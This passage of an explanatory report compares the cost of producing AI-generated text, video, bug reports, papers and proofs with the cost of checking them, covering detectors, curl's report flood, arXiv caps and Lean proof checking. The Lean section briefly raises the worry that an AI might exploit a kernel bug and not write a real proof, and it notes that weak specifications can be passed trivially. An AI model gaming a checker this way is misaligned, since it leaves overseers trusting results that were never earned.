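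Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs and John Wieting of Google DeepMind, work for companies whose products did well. The datasets are also public, so some of the models may have been trained on the documents. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories that people had published or AI had generated after the models' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tested 1,000 recent news articles, and Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram labeled human-written. Some of these flags may be correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

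Writing from before ChatGPT is a cleaner test, because AI can't have written it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Admissions staff who judged a sample of the essays had an AUROC of 70%, measured against GPTZero's verdicts.

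#### Where text detectors fail

These results apply mainly to English prose of reasonable length. According to Pangram's own figures, quoted in eesel's *Pangram 4 review*, version 4 misses 0.34% of AI text in English but 5.3% in Urdu. The company doesn't offer it for computer code or for texts under 50 words. Older open-source tools can have much larger gaps. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on a multilingual benchmark and found that it caught only 15% of the non-English AI text.

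False positives vary as well, with the type of website and the length of the text. This matters to anyone who counts flags. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated the error rates separately for different kinds of page and corrected for them before concluding that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. (Most of these pages are presumably not fakes.)

Detectors have more trouble with edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) studied abstracts of academic papers. They found that detectors often flagged honest abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and mostly missed AI text that had been reworked to seem human. A student who asks AI to tidy up her own argument could therefore be more likely to be accused than one who sets out to deceive.

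Karr and colleagues tested GPTZero and an older version of Pangram, and neither flagged any unedited abstract from 2013 to 2015. Mistaking human prose for AI prose is a smaller problem than treating any sign of AI use as evidence that the author cheated. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's claims that version 4 can tell light polishing from full generation and catches nearly all disguised AI text, but these claims rest on Pangram's own benchmarks.

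Desai and colleagues partly address this problem by asking the model who wrote the words and, separately, who came up with the ideas. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, Gemini 4 Carbon identified the prose as AI-written in 81% of cases and attributed the ideas to a person in 98%. When AI had done everything, it attributed the ideas to AI in about 94%. A university that permits AI editing could act only on the answer about ideas. It would still need a rule on how much editing it allows, because some texts counted as AI prose in the study differ from the originals in only 2% of their words.

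#### Naming the author

Many fake texts impersonate somebody. The recipient wants to know whether the named author wrote the text, and detecting AI use does little to answer that, because the real author may use AI and the impersonator may not.

Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models can also often identify who wrote a text, if the author has published a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that the organisers of a 2020 machine learning conference had never made public. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. The method usually fails with unfamiliar authors. The model identified the author of only 4% of stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads.

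The same knowledge helps an impersonator. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the users it knew well and had identified from their real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated. A match in style is therefore weak evidence that a message is genuine. The method also works on people who never agreed to it, so using it to check authenticity removes some of the protection that anonymous reviewers and whistleblowers depend on.

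#### What a text check costs

At standard API prices, checking documents that average 751 words costs 2.7 cents each with GPT-6.1 Sol and 37.6 cents each with Pangram. Sol's price falls to about 1.3 cents if the customer can wait for a batch to finish, and Pangram's bulk rate is 20% below its standard price.

The fourteenfold price difference between Sol and Pangram is partly due to the type of contract. Adi calculates that Pangram's annual plan, at $45 a month for up to 1.5 million words, comes to $30 per million words if the customer uses the full allowance. At that rate, a thousand documents of 751 words would cost about $23, slightly less than Sol at its standard price. The monthly limit makes the plan better suited to a person uploading essays than to a platform screening every post.

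### The recurring cost of staying current

Training a detector looks like a fixed cost, but in practice the bill comes back with each important new generator.

Training examples for a detector can be cheap. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector in their test on clips that HunyuanVideo 1.5 had made from photographs of official speeches. When they tested it on other kinds of scene, its average AUROC across all the generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and on the commercial generators Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 it rose to more than 95%. HunyuanVideo needs 12 minutes per clip, so making one fake for each of the 71 real speeches takes about 14 GPU-hours, or $43 at $3 an hour. This excludes the cost of retraining and the researchers' time.

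It is hard to know which examples will help. When the team used clips from Wan 2.2 instead, the average hardly moved, and with LTX 2.3 it fell to 72.3%. Even the successful version got no better at recognising Kling 3.0, another commercial generator. Developers also can't always train on the generator that worries them. The platform where Shykula and colleagues bought their commercial clips forbids customers to use them for training, which restricts law-abiding detector companies but doesn't stop forgers.

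BitMind tries to keep up with new generators by running a permanent competition. Some participants earn rewards for supplying new fakes, others for submitting detectors that recognise them, and the organisers renew the test material about every four hours. The company then builds dated versions of its product from the results. Miyachi and Uys report that, on media from generators new to the oldest version, later versions raised the AUROC from 84.2% to 90.2% for images, over about five months, and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video.

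A vendor's cost per check depends on how many checks it runs. Suppose it spends $100,000 a month on new data, computing and staff. At a million checks a month, that adds ten cents to each, more than three times what Winston charges to check an image. At 100 million, it adds a tenth of a cent.

Customers may bear the expense through higher prices. In June 2026, Pangram's *Pricing* page offered 1,000 words for five cents. In late July the company released Pangram 4, which The Decoder describes as six times larger than its predecessor, and five cents now buys 100 words. Long documents cost ten times as much as before, and short ones up to twice as much. Pangram planned to retire the old version on 30 September, so customers couldn't keep the old accuracy at the old price. Over the same period, the price of generating text of a given quality kept falling.

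General-purpose models avoid much of this expense because AI companies already retrain them to sell for coding, research and other uses, and detection improves as a by-product. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues measured how often 72 models correctly judged who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2, from late 2025, 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, 94%. Among the models with a published score for general ability, that score correlated with detection accuracy at 0.94. The researchers suggest that newer models may also benefit from being trained on so much AI writing from the web.

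General models haven't done as well with images so far. The best one in VendorBench-100 caught about half of the fakes. But those tests used models from July or earlier, and until recently general models were also poor at detecting AI-generated text.

### Comparing the price of a check with what it reveals

The prices only partly support the conclusion that checking a video costs less than making it but reveals little, while checking a text costs more than making it and reveals a lot.

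For text, whether checking costs more than writing depends on the model that wrote it. GPT-6 Luna can produce a 751-word article for about a twentieth of a cent. Checking that article costs 50 times as much with Sol and about 700 times as much with Pangram. The same article from GPT-6.2 Astra costs about four cents, which is more than Sol's check. A forger who wants a persuasive text and also pays for the model's reasoning may spend several times more than the checker.

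Checking a video usually costs less than making one. The cheapest five-second clip in the earlier price tables costs 15 cents, and running an open-source detector on it costs a cent or less in computing. If a detection service charged per frame at image prices, a check would cost more than a clip from one of the cheaper generators, but about half as much as the $2 clip from Veo 3.1.

The detectors differ much more in accuracy than in price. Suppose 1% of incoming items are AI-made. With Gemini 4 Carbon's error rates on text, about 99% of its flags would be correct. With a video detector that catches 24% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine clips, only about 20% of flags would be correct.

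Some of that gap could close. The retraining experiment suggests that the worst video results come from outdated training examples, and nobody has yet published a test of the best commercial detectors on the newest videos. But text has a lasting advantage because copying doesn't change its words, whereas a video may lose some of the evidence detectors use each time a platform compresses it.

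## What it costs when people do the checking

When a detector can't settle whether a video is genuine, people have to look beyond the file, by checking the place it shows and talking to witnesses. This takes far longer than running software.

### One disputed video

In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, President Trump initially suggested that the missile could have been somebody else's, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American.

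A newsroom that wants to use such a video usually starts with its source. An image search on a few still frames can show within minutes that the footage is old or comes from another war, and the check can end there. If no earlier copy turns up, a journalist contacts the person who posted the video and asks who filmed it and from where, and whether other clips exist from the same few minutes. The journalist can also request the original file, which may still hold the metadata that social media platforms remove.

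The team then works out where and when the footage was filmed. It compares the buildings, roads and hills in it with satellite images and street views until it finds where the camera must have been. Shadows give a rough time of day, and weather reports and satellite pictures from before and after the strike narrow down the date. Journalists also call people who live nearby, perhaps through an interpreter, and compare their accounts with the footage.

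Forensic analysts look for contradictions inside the recording. They can check whether the shadows are consistent with a single sun, or whether the bang of an explosion follows the flash by about three seconds for each kilometre between the explosion and the camera. A video that passes all these tests is probably authentic, but the newsroom still needs a weapons expert to identify whose missile it shows.

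At CBC, a check takes from a few minutes to several hours. Assuming an hour of a journalist's time costs $50, including overheads, a five-minute check costs about $4 and a four-hour check costs $200. The three days that Jeff Yates spent on one COVID-19 video would cost $1,200. For comparison, a thousand pictures from Google's image generator cost less than $34.

A careless fake takes much less work to check than a genuine video. An editor can reject a fake after finding one decisive contradiction, such as a copy from two years earlier, but a genuine video has to pass every test before the editor can rely on it. A very good fake may take as much work as a genuine video, because it fails only at the last step or not at all.

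### What people can tell by looking

People are bad at detecting fakes with their own eyes and ears, though doing so would avoid most of this expense. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in October 2024, describes an experiment in which nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 judged whether images, audio and video were authentic or made with publicly available AI tools. They were right 51.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Accuracy was 49% for images, 51% for silent video, 54% for audio and 55% for video with sound.

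Asking more people wouldn't necessarily help. Only 10.7% of the participants recognised the most convincing synthetic picture as AI-made, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Participants also did worse on recordings in languages they didn't speak fluently, which is a handicap for a newsroom covering a foreign war.

The AI tools in that experiment are now more than two years old. Viewers of the newer clips in *DF26* also missed about half of the fakes, although they did better on genuine clips. Neither experiment tested a verification team that could trace a source or call a witness.

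In October 2026, CBS News reported an estimate by Hany Farid, a prominent expert on manipulated media, that half of the most popular online content is fake. *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* (Maiberg, 2026) notes that Farid co-founded GetReal, a company that specialises in detecting deepfakes, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Even if his estimate is right, it isn't the base rate of fakes among the items a newsroom checks, because staff choose those items rather than sampling them from popular content.

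### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, genuine recordings become easier to deny. A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. The denial takes one sentence and requires no fake, but the newsroom that published the recording may then have to pay for a full check and persuade the public, which is harder than satisfying its own editors.

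CSIS reports that people increasingly dismiss authentic media as AI-generated, especially around elections and in the Israel–Hamas conflict, where both sides have often called real footage fake. This doesn't show that the denials work.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling reports of real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw such reports, followed by hypothetical responses from the politician. When the report was in text, the false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. The same claim was largely ineffective against video.

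The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may have lost some of that protection. Viewers in *DF26* called about a quarter of the genuine clips fake, even though nobody in those clips had denied anything. A politician who disputes a real video today may therefore be addressing people who already have doubts.

### Security reports

Organisations that accept written submissions from the public face a different problem, because they have to read whatever arrives. One example is the project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is installed perhaps thirty billion times in phones, cars and other devices. In April 2019, the project began paying bounties for reports of security flaws through the platform HackerOne. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development.

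In 2025, the project received many reports of flaws that didn't exist. Confirmed vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% of reports in earlier years to below 5%. Some senders seemed to believe an AI model's output, so not every false report was a deliberate fake.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated how much time each report took curl's seven-member security team. Three or four members each spent between half an hour and three hours on a report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports arrived in one week that July. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

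The team first tried defences that took less work. According to LWN, a news site about free software, it added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming reduced bad reports but didn't end them.

The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without bounties. By then, the number of reports had dropped substantially. Stenberg thought the change of platform might be partly responsible, so the drop doesn't show how much effect ending the bounties had.

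The decline didn't last. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Nearly all were written with AI, and most were now very good. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the confirmed share is back to 15–16%, and that many of the remaining reports identify ordinary bugs. By late May, the team was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*). On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024 (Stenberg's weekly email, 18 May 2026).

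The table estimates what this did to the team's workload, assuming that a report still takes 1.5 to 12 hours.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 2 | more than 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | about 5% | 15–16% |
| Person-hours per week | 3 to 24 | at least 10 to 84 |
| Person-hours per confirmed vulnerability | 30 to 240 | about 10 to 80 |

The work needed to find each real vulnerability fell by about two-thirds, while the weekly workload more than tripled. The 2026 figures are probably too low, because reports are now long and detailed and a real flaw takes more work than a false one. Somebody has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Better AI has mostly rid curl of worthless reports, but its maintainers have less free time than before.

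In July 2026, the team stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while and saw virtually no downsides, though he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. Refusing reports permanently would be dangerous. One report revealed a flaw that the team rated high in severity, only its third such rating since 2021, so the team brought forward the release planned for 14 October by a few weeks. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

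The project has also begun handling reports in public. Stenberg acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes to spread it among more people. Each report in one batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities came with a reproducer, a small test meant to trigger the flaw, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg still filed them over several days to ease the load on the team. A reproducer lets a computer do part of the checking, but a person has to decide whether the behaviour it triggers is a security problem.

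### Scientific papers

Researchers use arXiv, an open online archive, to share papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check whether each paper meets the archive's standards of scholarly interest, but they don't review it in full. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In September 2026 it also received almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions.

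On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at once. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how quickly anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors submit large numbers of low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This can delay good papers from honest authors by days or weeks.

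Submissions rose again after the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. Submissions might have risen further without the cap, but it affects only people who would have sent more than two papers, and teams can easily avoid it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

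For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. The policy saved moderators' time, but careful authors who wrote about AI models had to post their work elsewhere.

#### Why each reader pays again

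After a paper is screened, each reader who checks its argument has to do more work. Ma traces this to the way papers are written. An author starts with something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, then flattens it into prose. To check the argument, a reader has to rebuild that network by finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions and testing whether the evidence supports the claims.

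Some reviewers already use AI to write their reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. He also cites benchmarks in which automated checkers caught far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter.

He proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a map of the argument that shows which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. Readers could then check one short step at a time. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each careful reader one hour, it saves time overall once more than ten people check the paper. But the author does all the extra work and the readers get the benefit, so journals would probably have to require blueprints. AI could also produce a plausible blueprint for a worthless paper, though a reader might still find the false step sooner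 than in twenty pages of prose.

### Job applications

Employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, says Anaïs Galdin, who teaches at the Tuck business school, in the school's article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* She and Jesse Silbert used click data to measure how long workers spent on each application. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more effort tended to be less tailored to the job, so employers could no longer treat a well-tailored proposal as a sign of hard work.

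Other things changed in the same period. Some employers may have started giving the work to AI, and workers may have applied for different jobs. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market in which they could remove only the written signal. They estimate that without it, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often. Employers would end up with less able workers, which can be expensive if a worker fails to finish the job.

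Traditional cover letters may be less affected, because much of a letter was never informative. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that language models improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

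An employer who shares that preference could use a text detector. Checking an average document with GPT-6.1 Sol costs 2.7 cents, so checking 60 letters at that price would cost $1.62. The detector could identify the applicants who wrote their own letters, but its results would also count against a good programmer who used AI to correct her English. Many of the proposals on Freelancer.com may also be too short to check reliably.

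### Making senders pay

Easily produced text overwhelms these queues partly because sending it takes so little effort or money. Institutions can therefore try to shift some of the burden of checking back to the sender through fees, caps, reputation systems or interviews.

#### Fees

A refundable deposit is the most precise of these tools. Suppose a sender has a chance p of being right, earns a reward R if so, and otherwise loses a deposit f. The expected gain from a submission is

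p × R − (1 − p) × f.

The average bounty at curl was about $1,150. With no deposit, someone whose reports are right 1% of the time expects to earn $11.50 from each, far more than the text costs to generate. A $50 deposit, lost if the report is wrong, turns that into an expected loss of $38. A skilled researcher who is right half the time still expects to earn $550 per report, down from $575.

A deposit works much less well when there is no reward. Under the same deposit, the skilled researcher loses an average of $25 per report, and a beginner who is less confident in her finding loses more. Since curl no longer pays bounties, a deposit could drive away the people its maintainers most want to hear from. Stenberg also objects that international payments and disputed charges would create work, and that a fee would exclude some people with genuine findings. He accepts, though, that the project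 may eventually need one.

#### Caps

A cap on submissions doesn't affect a newcomer who writes one paper a year, but it can restrict a productive researcher who works alone and has no co-authors to submit for her. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected submissions count towards arXiv's limit, so a beginner who misjudges the rules twice has to wait until the next month. She also argues that the supply of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record, while AI lets some researchers get results in days instead of months.

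Caps also require some control over new accounts, or a spammer can open several. Gault reports that since January 2026, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established one, where previously an academic email address was enough. A doctoral student whose supervisor publishes there can get one easily, but it is a real obstacle for someone who doesn't know anyone in the field. In May, arXiv added one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work, which deter people more when a banned author can't easily return under another name.

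#### Reputation

Reputation systems take little work to run because they reuse the results of earlier checks. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report, but Stenberg found that this was no real threat to new users, who could open another account the following week. To deter them, a platform has to make a new account worth less than an established one, which also puts every honest beginner at a disadvantage. Employers on Freelancer.com already rely more on reputation scores than they did before the site introduced its AI writing tool.

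#### Interviews and trials

A live interview or test gives newcomers a better chance to show what they can do, but the employer has to pay for it. Interviewing all 60 applicants for 15 minutes each would take 15 hours. At $50 an hour, that comes to $750, three times the highest typical bid for a job on Freelancer.com. An employer would have to shortlist applicants first, probably by reputation score.

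Another option, which Galdin suggests in Tuck's article, is to hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes. On a $250 job, that trial costs $25. Trying three people would cost $75, of which $50 pays for duplicated work. Newcomers earn money while they prove themselves, but only if the employer picks them for a trial.

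## Code and mathematics that a machine can check

Employers, moderators and maintainers need people to read what they receive because no program can reliably assess its quality. But programs can reliably check some work in mathematics and programming. Checking this work takes far less effort than producing it, and it doesn't matter whether the author is a person, an AI model or a fraud.

### Finding and checking

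Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633. Trying the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) leads to 89 on the 24th attempt. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 100-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering them by trying primes in order would take far longer than the age of the universe. Faster ways of factoring exist, but they still need far more work than the multiplication.

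The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence that makes a claim easy to check. Multiplying them shows that the answer is valid but not who found it, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants the factors.

### How a proof checker works

A proof in a journal is hard to check because it leaves out steps that an expert reader has to fill in. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, lets an author write both a theorem and its proof as code. Software turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", but the kernel rejects that step if the author has proved only something close to A.

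*Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the proof assistant's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Checking a proof doesn't require understanding its strategy, so the kernel can check one that no person could read in full. It also doesn't require trusting the author.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a new checker called con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. At an assumed rental price of five cents per thread-hour, that costs about one cent.

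People still have to trust the checker. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while it wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that con-leche never accepts a false theorem. This work only had to be done once, and every later proof can benefit from it.

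### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000 in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so if failures used as much computing as successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failed attempts included.

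Reading the papers can cost a similar amount. One of them, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, runs to 62 pages. At ten minutes a page, a specialist would need about ten hours to read it, which would cost just over $500 at $50 an hour. The proof also depends on two other new papers from the same release.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three came with Lean code. Another 14 papers needed repairs within four days of the release, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

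The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much reading time machine checking can save. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. He had no paper to go with it. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a draft in ordinary prose exceeded 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one reader would need about 21 years of full-time work.

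*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the checker Con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the proof on 64 threads, and another checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. At five cents per thread-hour, those runs cost about 17 cents and $1.85. Preparing the proof for the checkers takes more time and a large machine, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still certified the proof as correct only a day after the release.

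On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a human-written prose proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). AI can therefore make a faulty prose proof easier to reject. But if the readers had found no problems, they would have had much weaker grounds for accepting the draft than a Lean check provides.

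### What "checked in Lean" establishes

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, but that doesn't mean that a machine has confirmed 45% of the results. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
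4. Is the proof sound, or does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement and not a subtly altered one.

A person usually has to check whether a formal statement says what it is meant to say. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His version looks right, but it is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

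Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

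The amount people have to read varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines of Lean, using Mathlib definitions that experts had already vetted. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading those would take 28 hours and cost $1,400. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

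A committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a mathematical object. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still checking that the proof's definitions matched the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). Douglas and colleagues reported in a statement on 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

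The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. A proof checker can't detect this, because missing citations don't make a proof invalid. A certificate also doesn't explain the result. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from end to end.

### Four ways of checking code

Programmers have several ways to check code, and they differ in cost and in what they guarantee.

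| Check | Main cost | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Seconds of computing | The program never uses one kind of data where it needs another, within the limits of the language |
| Tests | Writing the tests, then seconds to hours of computing | The program gives the right results on the inputs tried |
| Code review | Minutes to days of a programmer's time | Nothing, though a good reviewer catches many faults |
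| Formal verification | Writing a specification and a proof, then minutes of computing | The program meets its specification on every input |

A type check can confirm that a sorting function returns a list of numbers, but not that the numbers are in order. A test can confirm that the function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass too. More tests help, but they can't cover every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

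Reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to test, but their time is expensive. In an early 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced open-source developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI tools. On a two-hour task, that is about 11 minutes, or $9 at $50 an hour. The small code change priced earlier costs at most 24 cents to generate. Since then, models have become able to write much larger changes, which presumably take longer to read.

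Many companies don't pay for a full review. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that AI produces more code than any individual can audit, and that the code often ships anyway. Christian Catalini, one of the economists behind the "cost to verify" model described earlier, warns that using AI to check AI can give false confidence when both systems share the same assumptions. He also expects a shortage of skilled reviewers because AI is taking over the junior work where people learn to spot mistakes.

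#### The falling price of formal verification

Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee, but until recently few projects could afford it. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites its developers' finding that the proof took about ten times as long as designing and writing the program. At that ratio, a program that cost about $100,000 to design and write (one work-year at $50 an hour) would need a proof costing about $1 million. The seL4 team also wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code.

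AI can now do much of this work. In *Lean*, a lecture from March, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose model translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Con-leche also took much less time than the seL4 ratio would suggest. Breitner first explained his idea for a new kind of checker to Claude on 30 July 2026. He later abandoned that design, but con-leche and its proof were finished and shipping with Lean by 15 October, eleven weeks after he first explained the idea. However, con-leche is a very different program from seL4, and Breitner supervised the work closely.

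Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI tends to write long proofs. In another project, pruning later cut an AI-written proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

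Some things still can't be proved, even though proofs now take less work to produce. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site written in Lean, a language designed for proofs. The site passes the official test suites, but most of the work was ordinary engineering, and only a few of the site's properties have proofs.

### The specification problem

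A machine can check only whether an item meets a specification, a precise statement of what the item should do. Someone still has to make sure that the specification matches what people want.

A specification is easy to get wrong, even for the sorting function. If it requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Similarly, if the specification for a compression program requires only that decompressing a file restore the original, a program that leaves every file unchanged would pass without compressing anything.

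With formal verification, people therefore review the specification instead of the code. If reading a line takes time c, reviewing a program of n lines takes c × n and reviewing its specification of s lines takes c × s. Review takes much less time when s is much smaller than n, as with the Riemann hypothesis, where a reviewer reads two lines instead of 17 million. It can take just as long for a website, where a full description of how every page should look and behave might be as long as the code. A line of specification may also take longer to read than a line of code, and someone has to write the specification.

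Some questions have no usable specification. For example, no formula can define, from the pixels alone, which pictures came from a camera. A machine can check bug reports like those sent to curl only in part, because a reproducer doesn't settle the whole question.

### Does AI improve fastest where checking is easy?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicted that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

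The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when the task has an objectively right answer and the scoring is fast, reliable and requires little enough computation to repeat thousands of times. It also helps if the score distinguishes a good answer from a slightly better one. People can make a task easier to verify by, for example, writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

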